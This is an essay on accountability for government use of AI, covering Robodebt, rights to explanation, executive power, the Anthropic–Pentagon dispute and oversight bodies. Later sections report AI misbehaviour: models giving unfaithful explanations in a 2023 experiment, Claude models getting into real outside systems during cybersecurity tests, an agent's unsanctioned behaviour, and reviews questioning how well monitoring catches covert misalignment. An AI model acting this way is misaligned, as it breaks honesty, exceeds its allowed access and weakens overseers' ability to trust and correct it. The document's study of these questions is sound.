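The government had several chances to stop the scheme. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee the next year did not mention averaging and said that the way officials assessed income would not change. Pilot results implied that 60 percent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme, but officials concealed important information and the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful.

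Individual appeals did not stop income averaging either. Many tribunal decisions rejected the practice, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department kept using it against other people. In 2019 a court order made with the government's agreement confirmed that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. By then the Solicitor-General had advised the government that aspects of the method were unlawful, and the government abandoned the practice.

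By that time the department had raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission. If all of them had appealed and each appeal had taken three hours, the hearings would have lasted about 1.3 million hours, a year's work for about 870 tribunal members.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group, also led to a A$112 million settlement in 2021. *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021) points out that the settlement was for interest on money people had repaid but did not owe, and that almost a third of the group received nothing.

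The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then uncovered evidence that strengthened the case against the government. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that officials had been dishonest about its legality. It also knew of several people who died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money. The anti-corruption commission later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people. It did not refer the two for prosecution, because important admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

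The new evidence allowed the class action to reopen, with claims that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were reckless about it. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) set aside the earlier settlement and approved a new one in June. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), or an average of A$3,800 each. People who missed the March registration deadline get nothing, as the Federal Court of Australia had warned in its *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

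A modern AI model would be unlikely to make Robodebt's mistake, but its errors could be harder to expose. Anyone with a few payslips could show that Robodebt's income averaging was wrong, but it takes an expert to show that a model misreads a certain kind of medical report. Either system can produce wrong decisions far faster than a tribunal can hear appeals, and a successful appeal may leave the fault in place for everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended publishing significant tribunal decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention, which would make it harder for a department to lose the same argument repeatedly without changing its practice.

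### Getting the real reason

European law gives people a stronger right to an explanation than Loomis had. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. A company might provide this by showing how different personal data would have changed the outcome, but handing over a complex formula is not enough.

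The court also held that a trade secret does not automatically override this right. If a company objects to disclosure, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. But the ruling concerns decisions under the GDPR's rules on automated decision-making, so the right may not apply if an official was meaningfully involved.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, including those that people make with AI. It covers most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including access to public benefits, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already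 provide it, and it is unlikely to help many people before the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

In the United States, credit is one of the few areas with a clear rule. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman note that a lender must give the specific, principal reasons for refusing an application. The federal consumer finance regulator took the position that this applies even when the lender uses a model too opaque to explain.

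Language models make it easy to supply reasons for a decision, but those reasons may not be the true ones. When an official asks a model why it recommended stopping a benefit, the model generates a plausible answer the same way it generates any other text, without looking up a record of what caused the recommendation. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave earlier models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and the arguments they gave for it almost never mentioned the pattern.

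An agency can test an AI's explanation by changing the fact it cites and running the case again. Suppose the AI writes that a claimant can work because an examination found normal movement in her back. An official could alter that finding in a copy of the file and rerun the case several times. If the AI still recommends stopping the benefit, the finding probably did not decide the case by itself. Without this test, the claimant could spend months disproving the finding, only for the system to reach the same result for another reason.

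People also invent reasons after the fact, and courts usually judge an official decision by its stated reasons without asking what the official was actually thinking. Pollicino (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* that AI systems should produce reasons that match the legal criteria and keep the records needed for review. An agency could go further and treat its stated reasons as binding. A claimant who disproved them would then win unless the agency started again with a new notice.

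### One case or every case

An appeal is the quickest remedy for one person, but few people use it. Patients' families sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm it used in decisions about care after a hospital stay. They alleged that about 90 percent of appealed refusals were reversed but only 0.2 percent of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if only one in ten of the other refusals was wrong, nearly 10,000 wrong refusals would go uncorrected. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract proceed and dismissed others, without deciding who was right about the tool.

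Class actions can include people who would never have appealed. They work best when everyone's case depends on the same question, as it did with the legality of averaging. In May 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to proceed collectively with a claim that Workday's recruitment software discriminated against them, because they were all challenging the same system. It may be harder to group people whom a language model has misjudged for many different reasons. Class actions are also slow, and people who don't register may get nothing.

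An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, can protect people whom the system has not yet judged. But early in the case, when the agency still holds most of the evidence, claimants usually have to show that they are likely to win.

Suppose a faulty system makes 1,000 wrong decisions a month and would run for four years if nothing stopped it, for a total of 48,000 errors. The table compares the remedies under simple assumptions.

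| Remedy | Wrong decisions prevented | Wrong decisions put right later |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals, if 10% of people appeal and 80% of them win | 0 | 3,840 |
| Class action after four years, if 30% register | 0 | 14,400 |
| Injunction after one year | 36,000 | 0 |
| Automatic suspension after two months | 46,000 | 0 |

Stopping the system early prevents the most harm but does not help people it has already harmed. After the injunction, 12,000 people would still need to appeal or join a class action.

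Automatic suspension means the agency agrees in advance to switch a system off when its error rate passes a set limit. Suppose the agency checks 300 randomly chosen decisions a month, normally finds that 2 percent are wrong, and suspends the system if it finds 13 or more errors. If auditors recognise every error, a false alarm would occur about once in ten years. If the true error rate rose to 6 percent, the agency would have about a 91 percent chance of suspending the system in the first month. The number of appeals would be a poor trigger, because a system that discourages people from appealing would appear to be improving.

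The office would also need to decide what happens to people's money during a suspension. If switching off the software leaves new claims unprocessed, people who need a first payment suffer. The agency can keep paying existing benefits and delay collecting alleged debts until an official has examined the case. For individual disputes, the Royal Commission similarly recommended that the agency not pursue a debt while someone was challenging it, unless a law expressly allowed it to.

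## What happens to the separation of powers when AI does officials' work?

Appeals and lawsuits mostly help people after a government has harmed them. Officials can sometimes prevent the harm, because carrying out a government order usually takes many people, and some may refuse. In practice, these officials limit what a US president can do, although the Constitution divides power among Congress, the president and the courts and does not list them as a fourth branch.

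### Officials as a check

Officials can refuse unlawful orders. According to Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by legal scholars, American law protects federal employees from punishment at work for refusing to break the law. Those who obey an unlawful order may face prosecution under a later president. Officials can also tell Congress or the press what is happening, as they did about the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They can delay an order or interpret it narrowly. They also use discretion, as a police officer does when letting a driver off with a warning.

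These checks often fail, as they did when Australian officials kept Robodebt running despite legal warnings. Officials can also misuse the same powers. A clerk who ignores instructions might protect someone by delaying an unlawful arrest, but might also delay a benefit that Congress has granted.

AI weakens these checks only where it takes over officials' work, and the federal government's inventory of AI uses gives a rough idea of how far that has gone. The latest inventory, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only about half (1,818) were in operation or on trial, and agencies classed 445 of the total as high-impact, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump promised to drain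 the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55.

The inventory is a poor measure of how much power AI has, because a translation tool and a system that shapes thousands of benefit rulings each count as one use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies omit many uses of ordinary commercial software from the individual list, unless they are high-impact. The high-impact count is also uncertain. FedScoop reported that some agencies removed that label around the time they had to meet safety requirements or stop using the systems.

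### A president's view on everything

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked in the Justice Department, makes the most developed argument that AI will shift power to the president. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes five ways this could happen. Three concern emergency powers, government propaganda and secret military systems. The other two, central control and total enforcement, most directly affect the work of ordinary officials.

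Central control builds on the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. Lawyers have mainly argued about whether the president may fire officials at will. Rozenshtein thinks a practical obstacle has mattered more. The executive branch has nearly three million employees, and a president has time to form a view on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, so career staff decide almost everything else.

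AI could remove that obstacle in four steps:

1. Developers train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts.
2. Agencies run memos and proposed decisions through the model, which flags any that conflict with the president's priorities.
3. Where the president has never considered an issue, the model predicts a view. It might infer a position on wetland permits from the president's energy policy.
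4. White House staff show the president a sample of the results and use the answers to correct the model.

Nevada's benefit appeals show how this might work on a smaller scale. Suppose a governor wanted referees to accept fewer reasons for leaving a job. If fifty referees wrote their own rulings, the governor's office would have to send them a written instruction, and some would probably ask whether it was legal. If one model drafted every ruling, a technician could change its instructions in an afternoon. The referees would still sign the rulings, but they might see only that the drafts had become stricter.

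There is little evidence that anyone has built such a system for a president. Rozenshtein's closest example is the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, which used an AI model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a chance to resign. It later asked staff to list their weekly accomplishments. Rozenshtein has since said he doesn't know how far it got in analysing those lists.

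In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith pressed Rozenshtein on whether a model could predict what a president wants. They discussed a second American strike on a suspected drug-smuggling boat. Trump had said he would not have wanted the strike, but Rozenshtein thought Trump would "absolutely" have ordered it. If a president's own words and an expert's prediction can conflict on such a prominent decision, it is unclear which answer a model should learn.

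Goldsmith also objected that presidents learn from their officials. When agencies argue over a decision, they bring up facts the president didn't know, and a model trained on the president's existing opinions might never produce them. Rozenshtein replied that whether government needs this deliberation is an empirical question, and that the system only has to carry out the president's wishes better than the present bureaucracy does. He settled for the more modest claim that making a president even 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal.

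That claim is plausible, but the extra power might not go to the president. If the model guesses wrongly about wetlands, the president will probably never find out. The people who choose its training data and decide which results the president sees would then have much of the control.

### Enforcing every law

Governments have never had enough staff to pursue every breach of the law, so police and prosecutors have to choose which cases to pursue. The Supreme Court has accepted this, and judges generally do not review an agency's decision not to act. Rozenshtein points out that software able to detect every breach and prepare every case would remove the shortage that justifies this discretion. A president could order one system to find everyone who has overstayed a visa and start proceedings against them all. The president could even argue that the Constitution requires this, since it tells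 presidents to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed.

Total enforcement can make a law much harsher even if its text stays the same. Suppose a law carries a $500 fine, a million people break it each year, and officials catch 2 percent of them. The fines come to $10 million, an average of $10 for each breach. If software caught everyone and behavior didn't change, the fines would come to $500 million. Many people would start obeying the law, but anyone who still broke it would face 50 times the expected penalty. Congress could restore the old expected penalty by cutting the fine to $10, but it would have to make similar cuts for thousands of laws whose penalties it set on the assumption that officials would overlook minor breaches.

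A government that could detect every breach might still punish only some of them. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that combines camera footage, purchased data, intelligence and mortgage applications to identify possible crimes. It would probably find thousands that nobody knew about. A malicious government could then investigate its opponents and ignore its allies. Each case might be factually sound, and defendants find it hard to prove that prosecutors singled them out.

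Selective prosecution seems a more realistic danger than total enforcement, because courts can hear only so many cases and somebody would still have to choose among them. Today, a government that wants to prosecute an opponent first has to find an offence, which takes investigators' time and may need their cooperation. If every offence were detected, the government could start from a list of the opponent's offences.

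### Fewer refusals and fewer leaks

The Lawfare agenda, by Rozenshtein and others, predicts that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy prevents it. It describes four risks but gives no case in which an AI system has already caused them.

AI systems may resist unlawful orders less than human officials do, because they have no career to protect and no fear of prison. The agenda assumes that agencies will optimise them for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. But obedience is a design choice, and commercial models already refuse some requests, so a legislature could require government models to refuse some too.

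Scandals may also be less likely to come out. Agencies will design their systems to keep secrets, and fewer people will be there to reveal them. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a military system that analyses video, can do work that used to take 2,000. If each person who knows about an abuse independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one of 2,000 people does so is about 86 percent (1 − 0.999^2000). With 20 people, it is about 2 percent. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures only illustrate why the number of potential whistleblowers matters.

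The third risk is that the government acts too fast for courts to stop it. An injunction can protect people only if a judge issues it before the action is complete. If software cancelled 100,000 residence permits overnight, the permit holders would have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to get, particularly from the federal government.

It may be difficult to tell who an AI agent was acting for. Someone who meets a police officer can usually confirm that the officer works for the government. But if an AI agent broke into a rival politician's email, investigators might be unable to trace the break-in to an agency, let alone to the official who gave the instruction.

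Software can also make the last problem easier to solve, because an agency can record every instruction its AI system receives, whereas a conversation between two officials may leave no trace. But if only the executive can read or delete those records, Congress and the courts may learn less than they would from one clerk willing to talk.

### The case for obedient systems

Bureaucratic resistance weakens democratic control of government. Voters choose a president partly to change what the government does, and they can't vote out a career official who quietly delays the change. The Supreme Court has stressed that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. On this view, an AI system that applied the president's policies in every office would make government more accountable. Rozenshtein thinks the court's argument is poor, but accepts that tighter control through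 AI follows from it.

AI could also treat people more consistently, because one model might give the same answer to two claimants when different officials would have disagreed. Rozenshtein accepts that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection could favour automated enforcement for this reason, and that due process could too if AI proved more accurate than officials. He wants government to use AI and expects it to bring faster services and less bias.

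The argument is strongest when the system follows the law rather than the president. Congress is elected too, and it passes laws that some presidents dislike. Suppose Congress grants a benefit to part-time workers and a later president opposes it. A model trained on the statute would pay every eligible worker, while one trained on the president's opinions might produce a reason to refuse every one. Both would be more consistent than human officials, but only the first would be executing the law faithfully.

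Congress and the courts could use AI to keep up with the executive. The Lawfare agenda asks whether it could help members of Congress negotiate and draft laws quickly in response to abuses, or help them sort out constituents' problems with agencies. Judges often defer to an agency because it has more expertise, and AI could give judges expertise of their own. But Congress has 535 members who disagree, while a president can give a single order. The executive also does far more of the day-to-day work that AI can speed up, so equal access to AI would probably not preserve the current balance.

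### Who interprets the law for an AI?

A law-following AI is designed to refuse instructions to break the law, even when they come from the government that owns it. O'Keefe and others have proposed requiring government AI systems to work this way. The requirement would preserve one of the most valuable things officials do, which is to refuse illegal orders, because a president could not get around unwilling officials by replacing them with software.

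Clear cases are fairly easy. A system could refuse to fabricate evidence for a warrant or to spend money that Congress had forbidden an agency to spend. But officials and their critics usually disagree about what the law means, and someone has to decide which reading the system will follow.

If the developer decides, a private company settles a question of public law. The president's lawyers could decide instead, but they work for the person the rule is supposed to restrain. The Lawfare agenda notes that opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel increasingly shield officials who take legally doubtful actions. If every government AI system had to accept those opinions, one biased memo could change the behaviour of all of them at once, whereas some human officials would at least hesitate.

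Courts have the best claim to decide, but they are slow and rule only on disputes that people bring to them. A workable design might have the AI follow binding court rulings, refuse clear breaches and refer doubtful cases to a named official, who would have to record a decision. Another question on the agenda is whether systems could be built to comply with court orders automatically. That would be especially useful against a fast-moving agency, since an order to stop would reach every instance immediately.

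Even an AI that follows the law perfectly could do harm because, as O'Keefe points out, the law always has gaps and a capable AI will be good at finding them. Rozenshtein adds that nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means.

### Constitutions written by companies

AI companies try to cover these gaps with documents that describe how their models should behave, often called constitutions or model specifications. O'Keefe explains that these documents contain some firm rules, such as never giving serious help to people who want weapons that could cause mass casualties. They also describe a general character meant to guide the model when no rule applies. O'Keefe thinks character matters for government systems too, but that Congress could not sensibly define it in a statute.

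Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026, and Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. These documents differ from a public constitution mainly in who controls them.

| | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft code | US Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The company | The company | A convention of state delegates wrote it, and the states ratified it |
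| Who can amend it? | The company | The company, which plans a revision to guide development from 2027 | Usually two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then three-quarters of the states |
| Who enforces it? | The company, which uses it in training | Nobody yet, since the draft was not in use for training when it was published | Mainly the courts, with Congress, voters and officials who swear to uphold it |

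Someone who thinks Claude has departed from Anthropic's constitution can complain to the company or publish the evidence, but the document gives them no court to appeal to. Anthropic could also change the text tomorrow. This makes a mistaken rule easier to fix than one in the US Constitution, which was last amended in 1992. But it is a serious weakness in a document meant to restrain a government, because the government can pressure the company to change it.

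Anthropic's constitution generally gives first priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, and Microsoft's draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. These priorities help if the danger is an AI acting on its own, but they do not settle what a model should do when the humans disagree, for example if a president orders it to continue a programme that a court has told the government to stop.

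### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far a company can limit a government's use of its model. The military had used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The facts here come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

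In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

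At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise the department would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use emergency production powers to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March.

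Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure. The statute in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Lin rejected a separate claim based on the separation of powers.

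On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a form of manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy.

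The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to guard against hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The split also shows how hard it would be to build a law-following AI, since three experienced judges could not agree on what "manipulate" meant in the same definition.

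The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual, and that once a model was deployed, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used it, and could not change the model or switch it off. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training, so a defence system that relied on Claude might fail to act when needed. These statements may be compatible, because Anthropic could train a restriction into a future model even if it couldn't alter one already in use. But Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it, which should give them a chance to find such a restriction.

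The appeals ruling still lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

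### A check or a veto?

The Pentagon's supporters see Anthropic's limits as a veto by an unelected company over uses that Congress had not forbidden. A commander planning an operation needs to know that the software will work, and Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

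But a supplier that refuses to sell something does not stop the government from buying it elsewhere. Hegseth himself said the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Anthropic's limits would come closer to a veto if no other company could do the work, or if the military depended on Claude so heavily that replacing it would take years. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests it could manage without it, though not easily.

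It also matters whether a limit is fixed in advance. If a contract excludes autonomous weapons, the military knows what it is buying. But a supplier that decides case by case during an operation takes part in military decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. An offer to make exceptions may have been meant as flexibility, but it gives a company more discretion than a flat prohibition does.

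Company limits are a fragile check. They protect the public only while the company chooses to keep them, and a competitor without limits can take the contract. If the government can also exclude a company from military work for having limits, as the appeals court's reading seems to allow, most suppliers will probably drop them. A company can reliably do no more than make the disagreement public, so that an elected legislature has a chance to settle it. Congress could forbid AI-run mass surveillance of Americans or explicitly permit it, and either way voters would know whom to hold responsible.

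### Approval by Congress

Congress can't foresee every choice that goes into a government AI system, so O'Keefe proposes that Congress also approve the most dangerous systems individually. The proposal is modeled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one system does most of a department's work, the system's design may matter as much as who runs the department.

Congress would first pass a law that forbids AI in certain functions unless it has given permission. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Narrow tools that seem unlikely to displace many officials could have permission in advance. Any other system would go through these stages:

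1. An agency develops and tests a prototype, for which it needs no further permission.
2. The president sends Congress a proposal that describes the system, its safeguards and test results, who may use it and for what.
3. Congress negotiates changes and passes an ordinary law that permits that particular system.
4. The agency may make only the kinds of changes that the law allows. Officials and suppliers who deliberately deploy a system without permission face civil or criminal penalties.

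This plan's main strength is that it changes what happens when Congress does nothing. A deadlocked Congress now leaves the executive free to deploy whatever existing law permits, but under O'Keefe's rule the system would stay off until Congress approved it. Deadlock would therefore block useful systems too. Congress struggles to pass a budget, so it might take years to approve a tool for finding missing children. O'Keefe accepts that Congress is gridlocked and would need its own technical staff, but sees no safe way to automate the executive without more congressional oversight.

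If Congress had to approve every new version of a model, agencies would be stuck with old ones, but if it allowed improvements freely, the system in use after two years might have little in common with the one it approved. O'Keefe would let Congress specify which changes are acceptable and set an expiry date, which seems sensible. But a supplier can change a model's behaviour considerably and call the update maintenance, so the permission would need to require repeat tests.

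The plan would also do little when the same party controls Congress and the presidency, since members might approve whatever the president wanted. A president could veto the original law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Rozenshtein raises this problem about any statute that restricts presidential power. Such a law may have the best chance of passing if it takes effect only after the next presidential election, since neither party would know at the time of passage which of them it would restrain.

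Other remedies would require Congress to act less often. Rozenshtein suggests that emergency declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them, which would stop a brief crisis from justifying permanent surveillance. The Lawfare agenda raises the question of whether people should be able to sue the federal government for damages when its AI violates their rights, and whether systems could report automatically to congressional committees. Such reports would partly replace the whistleblowers lost to automation, provided the executive couldn't edit the reports first.

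Congress could also reserve some jobs for people, for example by requiring a human prosecutor to bring every charge and a human officer to make every arrest, however much AI helped to prepare the case. Rozenshtein warns that human approval may become a rubber stamp under such requirements, and experiments in which human reviewers missed many errors support that worry. But those experiments tested whether people notice hidden errors. The problem with an order to arrest a judge or fire on a crowd is easy to see, and a person who receives it needs a conscience and some legal protection, more than technical skill, to refuse it.

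## Do public oversight bodies have the capacity they need?

An officer who refuses an unlawful order usually needs someone outside the chain of command to investigate the order. If software did much of the work that led to it, the investigator must also be able to examine the software.

An oversight body needs five things to do its job. It needs the legal power to demand evidence and make somebody act on its findings. It needs access to the system and to records of what the system did. It needs technical staff who can understand both, because a right to see source code is of little use if nobody in the office can read it. It needs enough time to finish before the supplier replaces the model. And it needs independence, so that the people it investigates can't dismiss its staff, cut its budget or edit its conclusions.

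### Regulators, watchdogs and testers

Three kinds of public body do most of the oversight of AI: regulators, auditors and testing institutes. In the EU, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, regulates general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. The United States relies heavily on auditors of the government itself. Each large agency has an inspector general, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models.

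| Body | Legal power | Access | Technical staff | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can fine developers and restrict or withdraw models | Can demand documents and test models | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 | Part of the Commission, which also promotes AI |
| EU national authorities | Can fine companies and order fixes | Can demand documents, data and sometimes source code | Law requires expertise but sets no number | Main high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Law requires it, but each government sets the budget |
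| US inspectors general | Can only recommend | Agency records, plus subpoenas for outside documents | Varies by agency | Usually report after the harm | President can remove them |
| GAO | Can only recommend | Agency records | About 3,500 staff, mostly not AI specialists | Reports often take many months | Works for Congress, and its head serves 15 years |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statutory powers when created | Depends on companies' agreement | Specialist testers, with £66 million for 2025–26 | Often tests before release | Part of a government department |
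| US CAISI | None over developers when created | Depends on companies' agreement | Small, with up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Can test before release | Part of the Commerce Department |

The EU regulators have the strongest formal powers. The AI Office can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But its staff of 125 is small for overseeing models that change every few months, and some of them write guidance instead of examining models. National authorities are further behind, as many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them.

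American watchdogs are well placed to see how an agency uses AI because they can read its files, as the inspector general at Veterans Affairs did for a report on 8,000 automated decisions or letters. However, an inspector general can't order the agency to reopen a claim, and the job is less secure than it was. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at Veterans Affairs. A federal judge later held that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The Veterans Affairs office kept publishing audits after the dismissal, including the one on automated decisions.

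GAO is harder for a president to influence, since only Congress can remove its head. But Congress also controls GAO's budget. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting that budget, about $812 million, roughly in half, but the cut did not pass.

The testing institutes, by contrast, can hire people who understand the models, but a company that dislikes their questions can stop cooperating. Their work can still be useful. For example, the British institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent while testing Claude Mythos 5, an incident that Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

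None of these bodies has all five. A government could in principle combine them, for example by letting an inspector general borrow a testing institute's engineers. But those engineers would need permission to examine the supplier's model as well as the agency's records.

### What METR could see

Private evaluators have taken on some of the work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, assesses what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, but it has no legal powers. In early 2026 it ran a pilot review with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Its later reviews of Anthropic show how much such reviews depend on what a company agrees to share.

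In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developers did not intend. Its case was that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the damage if those two claims were wrong.

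Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or block their review but did neither.

They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put much less weight on the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

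METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion but not most of the argument for it. The part it did accept is the most likely to stop holding as models improve. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, each more capable model needs a new assessment.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR spent about 11 weeks on a separate project examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. With this greater access, METR also became more critical of one of Anthropic's judgements. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already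 have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

Readers can't check much of this for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of progress, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may well be true, but a public regulator could read the evidence in confidence and act on it, whereas METR could only publish its conclusions.

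### What voluntary review can't settle

Outside review can improve a company's own checking. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real outside systems. Its staff discovered that the search had missed some records only when they were gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer. Those records contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

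That favours voluntary review, since METR prompted the discovery just by asking for the files. But a small team could verify little unaided. Six people each reading 100 records a working day would need about 61 years to read 9.2 million. They would have to sample the records or rely on an AI model to read them, and if that model were Claude, it might miss what Anthropic's own search missed.

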